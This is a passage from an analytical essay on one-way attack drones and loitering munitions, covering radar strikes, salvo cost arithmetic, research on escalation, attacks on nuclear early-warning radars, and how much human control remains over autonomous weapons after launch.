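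This is some of the best evidence from any of these wars, because journalists did the counting and neither government chose the images. It shows that Iran's attacks hit air-defence equipment. However, the total covers all Iranian airstrikes, including those with missiles, so it does not show how many of the radars were hit by Shaheds.

Emission control does not protect a radar from a drone that flies to coordinates. The crew has to shoot the drone down, jam its navigation or move the radar, and a large early-warning radar on a concrete foundation cannot be moved. Because of the threat from Iran, American commanders considered some bases too dangerous to staff at normal levels and moved most of their personnel out of range at the start of the war. By late April, seven American service members had died in strikes on bases and more than 400 troops had been injured, again counting all weapons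 together.

### LUCAS and the radar-homing Geran

American forces first used LUCAS drones on 28 February 2026, in an operation that struck Iranian command facilities and air defences, among other targets. Aircraft and missiles also took part, and the list of targets covers the whole operation. The drones may have hit a command post or a radar that day, but the list doesn't show whether they did.

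Later evidence has revealed more about the drone's equipment than about its results. The video said to come from Iraq shows a nearly intact LUCAS, which suggests that at least one came down without exploding. If the location is right, the drone either fell short of Iran or was aimed at something in Iraq. A failure rate can't be estimated from one failed drone, especially since drones that exploded could not be filmed afterward.

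The success of the wider air campaign is also weak evidence of how well the drones worked. Fontanellaz points out that the attackers had overwhelming superiority over Iran's obsolete air force, and that Iran had few modern air-defence systems to cover a very large country. Many of Iran's weapons survived mainly because it had dispersed them, camouflaged them or put them underground. Cheap drones may have done well because more expensive weapons had already weakened Iran's air defences, or they may have helped to weaken those defences themselves. Telling which would require knowing the drones' targets and the order in which the weapons arrived.

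A Russian Geran-2 was reportedly recovered in March 2026 with a radar-homing device, but the public evidence, though physical, is very limited. The four directional antennas could belong to a seeker or to a receiver that only records radar locations and passes them on, much as the Pakistani source described for India's Harops. An engineer would need to trace the device's output to the flight controls or recover the software to establish that the device steered the drone.

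If the device was a working seeker, Russia had built at least one long-range drone that could threaten Ukrainian radars without being given their exact positions. A crashed drone does not show that any such drone has hit a radar. It also does not show how many Russia has made, because some parts that investigators first found on a single Geran later became standard and others did not.

### Can anyone tell whether a person approved the strike?

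Investigators can often identify a munition from its wreckage, and photographs and satellite images can show what it damaged if the damage is large enough. But the damage doesn't show whether somebody approved the attack. A Mini Harpy would leave the same crater whether it attacked a radar in its autonomous mode or dived after an operator's approval.

A datalink antenna in the wreckage shows that an operator could have been involved, but not that the link was working in the last minute or that anyone was watching. A complete wreck with no receiver for commands would be more informative, since nobody could have approved or stopped that attack after launch. Even then, a person might have picked the exact target beforehand and entered its coordinates. An investigator would have to examine the seeker and software to rule that out.

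Video from the munition's camera has a similar problem. It can show a box around a radar vehicle before the munition dives, but either an operator or recognition software could have drawn the box. The attacker's records would be much better evidence: the mission file loaded before launch, the commands sent over the datalink and the time an operator confirmed the target. Investigators might recover some of this from a memory chip if it survived the explosion and was not encrypted. Otherwise the records stay with the armed force that launched the weapon, which has military and possibly legal reasons to keep them secret.

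India could settle the question for the 8 May strikes by releasing such records. It did not even name the munitions in its public statements that month.

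## What changes when the attacking aircraft is built to be lost?

An aircraft that doesn't have to return can strike targets about twice as far away on the same fuel. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the range of the Shahed-136 at up to 2,000 km. If it had to return, it could attack targets no more than 1,000 km away. It also doesn't need landing gear, a runway or an engine that lasts for years. Nobody is on board, so the attacker risks no pilot and needs no rescue force.

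The attacker gives up reuse, and whether this saves money depends on how often the enemy would shoot down a reusable aircraft. The MQ-1 Predator, a reusable American drone, cost just over $4 million. If the enemy shot one down every 114 flights, or about 0.9% of the time, the average loss per flight would equal the $35,000 price of a Shahed. The Predator also uses up a missile in each attack, so the actual break-even rate is lower.

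Losses can stay very low over a country without serious air defences, but probably not near a working missile battery. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the political scientist Joshua Schwartz quotes a Ukrainian pilot who found the reusable Turkish TB2 drone "almost useless" once Russia had built up its defences.

Aircraft built for a single use often cannot return and land. A bomber pilot who is unsure of a target can land with the bombs still on board. Some small loitering munitions can also land, but a Harpy that finds no radar destroys itself. If a camera-guided munition that cannot land is running out of fuel, its operator will lose it whether or not it attacks. That makes it somewhat tempting to attack a doubtful target, though it is hard to know how often operators give in.

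Officials and companies often call cheap drones "attritable". An attritable aircraft normally returns from its mission and flies again, but costs little enough that its owner can accept losing some, whereas an expendable one never returns. Horowitz and Kahn use "attritable" more loosely, for anything cheap and easy to replace. What counts as cheap also depends on the owner. In an American wargame described below, one player called the $4 million Predator "a mostly disposable asset".

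An expendable weapon is not necessarily cheap, either. China reportedly paid $55–70 million for about a hundred Harpys in the 1990s, or more than half a million dollars each, although the price may have included launchers and support.

### The arithmetic of a salvo

Horowitz and Kahn put the price of a Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000 and write that defenders can often shoot down up to 80% of a barrage. Suppose, then, that each drone has a 20% chance of hitting a particular radar, independent of the others. The probability that at least one of ten drones hits it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the ten together cost $200,000 to $500,000.

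Each extra drone adds less to the chance of hitting the radar at least once. The first adds 20 percentage points and the tenth adds under three. On average, two of the ten hit the radar and eight come down somewhere else, possibly with live warheads. The price of the salvo doesn't include any harm those eight do to people on the ground.

Even at the higher price, the attacker comes out ahead financially if the radar is worth more than about $560,000, which is $500,000 divided by 0.89. Modern air-defence radars generally cost millions of dollars, so the attacker would still come out ahead even if the salvo worked much less often. But one hit may only damage a radar, and a crew with spare parts might soon repair it.

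The assumed 20% hit rate is reasonable as an average, but the assumption of independence is harder to defend. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that month and 886 hits, a rate of 17%. About 40% of the launches were decoys. If all the hits came from the 3,065 strike drones, their rate was 29%. Anokhin's hits and interceptions add up exactly to the launches, so a drone that simply crashed must be counted as one or the other, and some of the "hits" may have hit nothing important.

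But the hit rate varied widely from day to day. On 11 December it reached 45%. On the night of 26–27 December, Russia launched 519 drones and scored 25 hits, a rate of under 5%. If every drone had an independent 17% chance of hitting, 519 launches would produce about 90 hits, and chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 65. Drones launched on the same night evidently tend to succeed or fail together, because they face the same weather, jamming and gun crews, and many have the same distance to fly.

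The table shows how much this matters. In the middle column, each drone has a 5% chance of succeeding on half of all nights and a 35% chance on the other half, which still averages 20%. In the last column, all the drones succeed or fail together, as they might if planners gave them the same wrong coordinates.

| Drones | Cost | At least one hit, independent chances | At least one hit, good and bad nights | At least one hit, shared fate |
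|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000–50,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | $100,000–250,000 | 67% | 56% | 20% |
| 10 | $200,000–500,000 | 89% | 69% | 20% |
| 20 | $400,000–1 million | 99% | 82% | 20% |

Radar-homing munitions are especially prone to failing together. If the crew keeps its radar off, ten Harpys cost ten times as much as one and fail for the same reason.

The dependence can also help the attacker. If a battery has eight interceptors ready and none of them misses, it stops the first eight drones and the ninth gets through. This is how saturation works. Anokhin considers the steady depletion of Ukraine's air defences the most important reason for Russia's improved results. Yet hit rates were generally lowest in the largest attacks, though a low hit rate did not necessarily mean failure. Those attacks often went deep into Ukraine, and Russia also used them to wear down the defences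 so that its missiles could get through.

A good enough defence can defeat a very large salvo. In April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones at Israel, and by Israeli estimates none reached its target. If each drone had an independent 20% chance of reaching its target, an estimate from Ukraine, the probability that all of them would fail would be about one in 30 quadrillion. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 18%. Planners therefore can't assume the Ukrainian estimate applies to a small country with excellent defences and several allies helping to shoot down drones.

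### What the defender pays

A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Firing one at each of ten Shaheds would cost $40 million, or 80 to 200 times as much as the drones. A Coyote interceptor costs $125,000, so ten would cost $1.25 million, still more than twice the high-end price of the drones.

These ratios leave out the value of what the drone would hit. If a $4 million Patriot has an 80% chance of stopping a drone that would otherwise hit, firing it makes financial sense whenever the drone's target is worth more than $5 million. The case is stronger when lives are at risk. Defenders also use guns, jammers and small interceptor drones where they can.

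The more serious problem is that defenders can run out of interceptors. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, according to Horowitz and Kahn, and wants to make 2,000 a year by 2027. By 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates alone had counted 689 drones, along with 174 ballistic missiles that only an advanced interceptor could stop. Firing one Patriot at each drone would have used more interceptors than Lockheed Martin made in 2025.

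Russia announced a goal for 2026 of up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day, about six times the 166 Shahed-type drones, including decoys, that it launched on an average day in December. Anokhin noticed that launches had levelled off since the summer of 2025 and suspected that Russia had reached the limit of its factories or parts supply, so the goal deserves some scepticism. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon also wants large numbers of its LUCAS drone, but Horowitz and Kahn still found the production capacity for LUCAS unclear that month.

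Russia is building more jet-powered drones. They made up about 15% of its long-range attack drones in June 2026, a Ukrainian industry official told Janes, and Russia used five times as many in July. By August they made up as much as two-thirds of some strikes, according to a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman quoted in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026). Faster drones are harder to shoot down, but a jet engine probably costs more than a propeller engine. The usual estimate of $20,000 to $50,000 per drone may therefore be too low for future salvos.

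### Does sparing the crew make leaders readier to attack?

Hunting radars is one of the most dangerous jobs in air warfare, because the pilot has to approach missile crews who may be able to shoot first. Ladwig writes that expendable drones took over this work from crewed aircraft in May 2025. If a drone can do the same job with no greater danger to civilians, a commander has a good reason to use it, because sending a pilot would risk a life unnecessarily.

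The argument has two limits. First, if the drone is worse than a pilot at telling a radar site from the houses around it, some of the risk passes from a combatant to bystanders, who never agreed to bear it. Second, the argument applies only when the alternative is a crewed attack, because if the alternative is not attacking at all, no crew would be at risk anyway.

Critics of drones worry mostly about additional attacks like these. In *The Remote Revolution*, the MIT political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2025) agrees that uncrewed aircraft encourage leaders to use force more often, but argues that the resulting clashes are less likely to escalate. In passages quoted in Schleusener's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Lin-Greenberg describes a "moral hazard", meaning that leaders take more risks because their own side bears less of the harm, and predicts "more but milder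 conflicts".

A survey experiment supports the first half of this prediction. Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017) ran it for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, and reported it in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. Half of the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft, in otherwise identical disputes over territory. Among the 259 members of the American public surveyed, almost 52% approved of sending drones into airspace where the enemy had a 50% chance of shooting them down, and support for sending crewed aircraft was about ten points lower. The difference was smaller, but still statistically significant, among 656 mostly American experts and 263 members of the Indian public.

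Ten points is a noticeable but not enormous effect. The question was also about sending aircraft into disputed territory, which is a smaller step than sending a warhead.

Governments seem to care more about risk to the crew than about the price of the aircraft. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, not what it had cost. A low price probably has more influence on how many drones a government launches and how long it can keep launching them. It also lets poorer states, and movements such as the Houthis, make long-range attacks that would otherwise require an air force.

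Whether a lower threshold is bad depends on which attacks it adds. An extra strike could stop a massacre, or it could start a pointless border clash. Still, leaders who expect no losses of their own have one fewer reason to check whether an attack is necessary, so the extra attacks are likely to include more unnecessary ones. The people under the drone face the same danger as before and have no say in the decision.

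### Does losing a drone lead to less escalation?

The CNAS survey also asked respondents how their country should respond if an enemy shot down one of its aircraft. In the American public sample, 23% approved of shooting down the next enemy military plane to enter the disputed area if the lost aircraft was a drone, compared with 64% if it had a crew. But respondents were also more willing to shoot down an enemy aircraft in the first place if it was a drone (72%) than if it had a crew (45%).

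Treating approval as a probability gives a crude way to combine these results. A drone would be sent and shot down in 37% of disputes (0.52 × 0.72), against 19% for a crewed aircraft, but retaliation would follow in 9% of disputes with drones and 12% with crewed aircraft. Governments don't decide by opinion poll, so the figures only illustrate how drones could cause more incidents but somewhat less escalation.

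The pattern was weaker in India, where willingness to escalate did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between lost drones and lost crewed aircraft. Indian respondents were much more willing than Americans to escalate over a lost drone. The CNAS researchers suggest that Indians may be more used to cross-border fighting. It is therefore risky to apply the American results to South Asia, where India and Pakistan have since fought the best-documented drone exchange between nuclear powers.

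In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested the question with people closer to real decisions, 28 participants with military experience. He divided them into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, and three lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard. All three teams that lost the MC-12 recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did.

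There were only seven games, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a one in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. The discussions also differed, with an officer whose team had lost a crew saying "The gloves are off," while players who had lost a drone joked about sending the enemy a bill.

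In a survey of 158 American officers, respondents also preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. The effect therefore does not depend entirely on somebody dying.

Some real cases are consistent with the idea that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, though each has other explanations. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down a US drone, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

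All of this evidence concerns the side that loses an aircraft. That side's reaction matters little for a one-way attack drone, because the attacker planned to lose it. The attacked country's reaction is what matters, since a strike on a radar can kill soldiers there whether or not the attacking aircraft has a pilot. Neither experiment tested how the attacked country would react.

Iran's attack in April 2024 is closer to the right kind of case. Israel replied with a small strike on an air-defence system near Isfahan, and Schwartz argues that Iran's use of drones and missiles helped both sides to stop there. But he attributes much of Israel's restraint to how little damage the attack did, and foreign governments were also pressing Israel to hold back. If ten of those drones had hit a barracks, the fact that they carried no pilots would hardly have reassured anyone. Cheap drones may limit escalation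 partly because they so often fail, and that effect would weaken as they improved.

### Drones as steps in the May 2025 crisis

India's first strikes, on 7 May, deliberately avoided Pakistan's air defences. Clary argues in his paper for the Stimson Center that attacking them might have killed soldiers and undercut India's claim of restraint. A day later, India attacked Pakistani radars with drones and described this as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity" as Pakistan's own drone raids.

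Drones may have given India a limited way to respond without sending pilots. Or they may have made attacks on Pakistan's armed forces seem acceptable when India had avoided them the day before, which made the cruise missile strikes of 10 May a smaller step. A commentary published by BASIC, a British think tank concerned with nuclear risks, describes the drones and then the missiles as successive steps in escalation. Ladwig calls drones "a central escalatory dynamic" of the conflict. But India had lost aircraft on the first night, which gave it a strong reason to attack air defences by any available means. The order of events doesn't show what would have happened without drones.

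India's message about matching intensity also had a weakness. Pakistan denied launching any drones, so its public heard that India had attacked without provocation. Pakistan's commanders presumably knew the denial was false, but leaders in a crisis have to answer to a public that may believe it.

McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from India and Pakistan for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*. She concludes that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, and that this confidence made them take more risks with conventional weapons. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. The interviews took place after the crisis had ended safely, which may have made it easier to remember as controlled.

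### Blinding a nuclear-armed state

Besides the radars that guide air-defence missiles, nuclear-armed states use early-warning radars to detect incoming ballistic missiles in time to launch their own. An attack on an early-warning radar can make a government fear for its ability to retaliate against a nuclear strike.

Ukraine attacked two such sites in Russia in May 2024. Drones damaged at least one of the two radars at Armavir, near the Black Sea. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* described this as apparently the first attack of its kind. The second attack targeted Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. Neither attack required a radar seeker, because both sites were at known,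 fixed locations.

A Ukrainian intelligence source said that the Russian radars at Armavir and Orsk monitored Ukrainian forces in the south of the country. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition on Ukraine's Using American Weapons Against Russia*, the nuclear policy expert Acton (2024) thinks this is partly true of Armavir. He calls that radar "entangled", meaning it serves both nuclear and conventional purposes. It could probably detect some of Ukraine's American-supplied ballistic missiles, but only over a small part of the war zone, including Crimea, and those missiles were already getting through. The Orsk radar was too far away and faced the wrong way to help Russia in Ukraine.

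Acton worried that if Russian leaders doubted they would see an American attack coming, they might fear losing their missiles on the ground and become readier to launch on a false or ambiguous warning. This could happen even if Russia did not retaliate for the damaged building. Russian leaders might also suspect that Washington had ordered the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. Russia's published doctrine allows for nuclear use after conventional attacks on its nuclear command system. Acton thought nuclear use unlikely in this case and louder threats or a higher nuclear alert more plausible.

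The other radars in Russia's network provided some backup, so the immediate loss was probably small. A Russian deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical response", but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. That one outcome is weak evidence that such attacks are safe, because the danger arises in the rare case when a disabled radar, a tense moment and a false alarm coincide. The military gain was modest at Armavir and there was none at Orsk, so even a small added risk of nuclear war seems unjustified.

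Ukraine could strike inside Russia by itself, using its own drones, while the United States was restricting the use of American weapons there. Long-range drones give more governments the means to start a nuclear crisis that involves other countries.

A radar-homing munition could also cause one by accident, because its seeker cannot detect what a government uses a radar for. Planners can leave strategic radars out of the target profile and keep patrol areas away from them, but only if they know which radars are entangled, and states tend to keep that secret. The government that lost the radar would have trouble distinguishing such a mistake from the start of a larger attack.

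Striking near command posts carries a similar danger. Ladwig notes that India avoided Pakistan's core nuclear command sites in 2025 but struck near command centres around Rawalpindi, and warns that in a longer war one side could mistake such damage for an attempt to disable its nuclear forces. Pakistan's nuclear threats also apply to non-nuclear attacks, because its deterrence is meant to cover threats at every level, according to the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*.

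Commanders also need working headquarters to stop a war. India and Pakistan agreed to their ceasefire over a hotline between the officers who direct each army's operations, as McClafferty recounts. If a drone had hit either officer's headquarters that day, the fighting might well have lasted longer. A Harpy without a datalink that was already circling when the two men agreed to stop could have kept searching for a radar for hours.

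## How much control do people keep after launch?

The crew of an ordinary Harpy makes all its decisions before launch and can't call the drone back. A Harop's operator can call off an attack until shortly before impact, as long as the datalink works. Human control means being able to foresee and direct what a weapon attacks, where and when, and to stop the attack. How much control people keep depends on which decisions they leave to the weapon and how much can change before it explodes.

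### Who decides what

Somebody has to choose the class of target, the area and the time. Then a person or a machine has to pick an individual target, approve the strike and stop it if something changes. Picking and approving are separate steps because software can suggest a target for a person to accept or reject. The Mini Harpy can work this way when its radar seeker points the camera at a signal.

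| Decision | HARM missile | Harpy | Harop | Shahed-136 flown to coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of target | Planners or aircrew | Planners, who load the radar signals to look for | Planners, though the operator can change it | Planners |
| Area and time | Aircrew, for a flight of minutes | Planners, for a flight of hours | Planners, though the operator can move the drone | Planners, who enter one point |
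| Individual target | Usually the aircrew | The drone's seeker and software | Operator, on video | Planners |
| Approval of the strike | Aircrew, by firing | Nobody after launch | Operator, on video | Nobody after launch |
| Stopping the strike | Nobody, as far as public descriptions show | Nobody in the original version, but the drone aborts if the signal stops | Operator, while the datalink works | Nobody, unless the drone has a radio for commands |

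The Harpy is the only one of these four weapons that normally attacks a target no person has picked. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, use this distinction to separate autonomous weapons from others, and suggest "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" as clearer names. They note that a loitering munition's seeker may be no more sophisticated than a missile's. The Harpy differs mainly in how long it can fly. A crew that fires a HARM without a particular radar in mind will probably waste it, because the missile comes down within minutes.

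In practice, the distinction between anti-radiation missiles and loitering munitions is less clear. Over Kosovo, aircrews fired well over half their HARMs before a target radar had come on. Even if a crew knew roughly where a battery was, the missile's target depended on which radar switched on in the next few minutes, much as a Harpy's does.

The Harop's column is also somewhat uncertain. Watts and Bode list only cameras as its sensors, but they quote analysts who say it homes on radars by itself. If some version does, nobody picks the individual target in that mode either.

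### Why waiting matters

A Harpy flying at its published top speed of 185 km/h covers 370 km in two hours. If it can detect matching radars up to 20 km to either side, it searches about 14,800 km², slightly more than the area of Montenegro. It would search a smaller area if it flew more slowly or circled over the same ground. The 20 km range is an assumption, and a drone flying high over flat country could detect radars much farther away.

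By comparison, a missile that an aircrew fires at a known radar 50 km away arrives in two and a half minutes at 1,200 km/h. If its seeker accepts signals up to five degrees to either side of its course, it covers a triangle of about 220 km². The Harpy in this example covers nearly 70 times as much ground and searches for almost 50 times as long.

The time matters as much as the area. A truck driving at 60 km/h travels 2.5 km during the missile's flight and 120 km during the Harpy's search. Before firing the missile, someone can check a recent photograph of the radar and the houses near it, and the photograph will probably still be accurate when the missile lands. To do the same for the Harpy, planners would have to check every place in the strip where a matching radar might appear. The strip contains more than 110,000 patches the size of a circle 200 m in radius. Most are unsuitable for a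 radar, and good intelligence would rule out many more, but the planners would still rely on a general impression of the area.

Planners can greatly reduce the area by having the drone circle tightly over one point. At the same 20 km detection distance, a Harpy flying this way covers about 1,260 km², less than a tenth of the strip. But a boundary on the map limits only where the drone flies, so its seeker can still detect radars beyond it. To ignore those radars, the drone would have to estimate how far away each signal is, which the Harpy may not do. Even with a smaller patrol area, the drone still flies for hours, during which a friendly unit or a group of refugees could move into the area.

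In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the philosopher Devitt (2021) uses the example of an archer to show why time matters. An expert who waits for a lull in the wind before shooting has control over the arrow, even though it is out of reach once it leaves the bow. The archer has this control because the arrow lands almost at once, whereas a Harpy's planners have to predict conditions for the rest of the day.

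### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts apply similar reasoning to loitering munitions in general. They argue that people become less able to foresee and control each strike as these weapons search for longer and over wider areas. They quote the campaign group Article 36, which says this "follows logically" from the size of the area and the length of the search.

Their evidence is a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions made by companies in ten countries. For each one, they recorded the range, endurance, sensors and warhead, which parts of the flight and the attack were automated, and what the operator was supposed to do. They relied on published material, preferring manufacturers' brochures and defence ministry statements to press reports where they could, and did not use the weapons or observe any tests. They also wrote case studies of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

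All 24 munitions that Bode and Watts studied appeared to have some automatic navigation. Manufacturers presented most of them as having a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly let the operator abort an attack. But at least eight also appeared to have target-recognition software. Bode and Watts conclude that many munitions have a latent ability to attack without human approval, even if their makers say it is required. In early 2023, officials at AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

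The catalogue also shows how much the possible strike area varies. Excluding radar-homing munitions, the weapons had ranges of 5 to 50 km and could stay airborne for between 15 minutes and six hours. A 50 km radius covers about 7,900 km², 100 times the area covered by a 5 km radius. Some manufacturers have begun launching their munitions from aircraft or larger drones, which widens the area further. Fourteen of the 24 could carry a warhead designed for use against people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in towns and cities.

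Bode and Watts acknowledge the limits of this evidence. Companies exaggerate the autonomy of their products to buyers and play it down at the United Nations. Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, says the advertised autonomy often just means steering towards a target that a person has identified. The two researchers can't tell whether any armed force uses the autonomous modes. They chose the 24 munitions to include established makers, newer makers and weapons used in combat, so 18 out of 24 does not mean that three-quarters of the world's loitering munitions are meant for cities. They left out the Shahed-136, partly because there was too little data on it.

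The catalogue does not test the argument that longer searches weaken control. A test would have to compare how well crews predicted the results of short and long flights, or how often each kind went wrong. The argument is convincing for the Harpy, which picks its own targets. It is much less so for a munition whose operator approves each strike. Waiting can strengthen control in that case, because the operator can watch a building for longer before deciding. Bode and Watts acknowledge that loitering may help operators tell soldiers from civilians better than they could when firing a mortar or a rocket.

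### Can people command a weapon in advance?

There is a serious case that a Harpy crew already has enough control. Its planners choose which radars to attack, where and for how long. The kind of target they choose is also unusually easy to define, because few civilians own a fire-control radar and its signal is much more distinctive than the appearance of an office or a person with a rifle. Bode and Watts accept part of this argument. They write that a target profile for an armoured vehicle may be reasonable because civilians are unlikely to use one, whereas a bridge can change from civilian to military use and back, and a soldier can surrender.

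People used weapons against targets they could not see long before the Harpy. Scharre and Horowitz trace this back to the catapult, and note that a cruise missile may fly for hours after someone chooses its target. They argue that automatic guidance has given people more control over war, because an air force that can hit one building has less reason to bomb a whole district. In their view, human control depends on which tasks people hand over, and letting a weapon steer itself need not weaken that control.

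Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want armed forces to command autonomous machines instead of trying to control each action. Their model is mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and what limits to observe, leaves the method to them, and remains responsible for the result. They argue that constant supervision requires a radio link that the enemy will attack, and that it slows a fast machine to the speed of the person watching it. They place accountability with the whole chain of people who design, test, authorise and launch the system.

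Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had already suggested modelling such a command on the advance care directive, which a patient signs to tell doctors what to do if the patient can no longer decide. A commander would sign a similar "advance control directive" setting out what an autonomous weapon may do. The people who wrote it would first study the system in trials and simulations. They would slow down the simulation of a very fast weapon, and speed up that of a slow one so that they did not get bored during a long patrol and miss something. If the weapon later did something unreasonable, investigators could compare its actions with the directive.

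A directive for a Harpy could list the permitted radar types, the patrol area and the hour by which the flight must end. It could also require planners to cancel the launch if their information about the area was more than, say, an hour old. Staff would have time to review these limits with a lawyer and check them against a map of local hospitals, which an operator with ten seconds to decide cannot do. For a short flight over desert where only the enemy has radars, such a directive might give people better control than a hurried approval based on video.

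The comparison with mission command is weaker than Hepworth and colleagues suggest, though, because a human subordinate understands the purpose of an order as well as its wording. A pilot ordered to destroy a radar who sees that ambulances are now parked around it can guess that the commander would want to know. A Harpy can only follow its programming, and it has no sensor that could detect the ambulances.

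Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional scenario in which a loitering munition strikes an armoured vehicle and an officer sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. The uncrewed vehicle works out three routes, which differ in speed and danger, and prompts the officer to choose how much risk to accept. A Harpy without a datalink, by contrast, can't request human input. One challenge Hepworth and colleagues list is how to verify that a machine respects the same norms as a human subordinate. They also write that it would be difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use, although Scharre and Horowitz had classed the Harpy as one in 2015.

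The medical comparison has another weakness. A patient who signs an advance directive accepts the consequences for their own body, but a commander's directive affects people on the ground who have not agreed to it. The directive can still be useful, but their lack of consent is a reason to demand more certainty than a patient would need.

A reasonable test of human control is whether the planners could have said before launch which radars the drone might attack and what would be near them at the time. If they could, they exercised a form of command over the strike by deciding in advance. If they knew only that some matching radar might switch on somewhere in 14,800 km², they commanded the search but left the strike to chance. A Harpy mission could pass or fail this test, depending on what its planners knew.

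### When the enemy jams the datalink

The Harop's operator seems to avoid these problems by approving each strike, but this requires a working link, which the enemy has good reason to break. Pakistan reportedly jammed most of India's drones this way in May 2025. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* reports that drones in Ukraine became less effective from late summer 2024 as jamming and satellite-navigation spoofing improved, and that Ukrainian forces went back to guiding some drones by wire. Radio jamming doesn't affect a wire, but a Harop couldn't trail one for 200 km.

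People have to decide beforehand what a drone should do if it loses contact with its operator. It can crash in a safe area or circle until the link returns. Both options preserve the operator's veto, but they also let a jammer defeat the weapon. The drone can instead continue towards a target the operator has already approved, as Russia's Geran Seeker reportedly does, but then nobody can stop the attack. Or it can start choosing targets itself, in which case a human controls the choice of target only while the radio link works.

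Devitt's 2021 chapter describes a hypothetical drone that normally identifies a target using its own software, an operator and separate intelligence. Devitt suggests that if jamming leaves only the drone's camera and software, this may not be enough to justify an attack and the drone may have to withdraw.

Commanders and manufacturers have strong reasons to give these weapons more autonomy. The Belfer Center's report argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan because communications there may be impossible. AeroVironment's chief executive, quoted by Bode and Watts, has presented greater autonomy as a way to make the company's munitions less vulnerable to electronic countermeasures. In an April 2026 policy paper, the American advocacy group ARI calls jamming the strongest operational reason to remove the operator, but points out that jamming also leaves nobody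 able to correct a mistake.

### When the operator has seconds, or ten munitions

The operator of a loitering munition such as the Harop can sometimes study a site for several minutes while the drone circles. But the operator has to hurry if the target is about to drive away, the fuel is running out or gunners are shooting at the drone. After the dive begins, the operator has only seconds to notice a mistake.

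ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defensive systems that must react at once. Five seconds would prevent the person from approving a strike instantly and give them time to see that the vehicle in the picture is a school bus, but not to find out whether there is a school behind the wall.

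Even an operator with plenty of time may approve too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, warns that time pressure may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". The study takes this point from earlier work and did not observe operators itself.

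Better software may not solve the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen fifty correct suggestions in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely, even though it may be wrong.

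The same thing can happen before launch. ARI writes that American forces used AI during the 2026 war with Iran to produce targets faster than people could have alone, and that it was unclear whether analysts could properly assess the recommendations. This matters for a drone flown to coordinates because the person who accepts them makes the last human decision about the target.

Control is harder when one operator supervises several munitions. WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate, claims that one operator can "effectively control" up to ten of them in a coordinated attack. Suppose each munition needs the operator's full attention for one minute, at a random moment during the same half hour. The chance that at least two of those minutes overlap is about 97% with ten munitions, 51% with five, and under 7% with two.

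IAI's procedure for the Harop avoids most overlaps, because the operator searches with one munition at a time while the others wait. But ten munitions that attack one after another are much easier to shoot down than ten that arrive together. If one person has to approve ten simultaneous dives, they are approving a plan for the group, much as a Harpy's planners do. Shield AI plans to have one operator command a whole swarm of LUCAS drones, which could lead to the same result, depending on who picks the targets.

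There is no good public evidence from the wars of 2025 and 2026 on how often operators lose contact, how long they look before approving a strike, or how many munitions each operator supervises. Armed forces could work out all three from their own datalink records.

### Why a cheap drone may have no link

A drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a datalink to hit them, and its designers have reasons to leave one out. A satellite terminal adds cost and weight to an aircraft whose main attraction is its low price. The dispute over what the Pentagon paid SpaceX to connect LUCAS drones showed that a terminal can also make the attacker dependent on a private company. And a drone that sends back video emits radio signals that defenders can detect and use to locate it.

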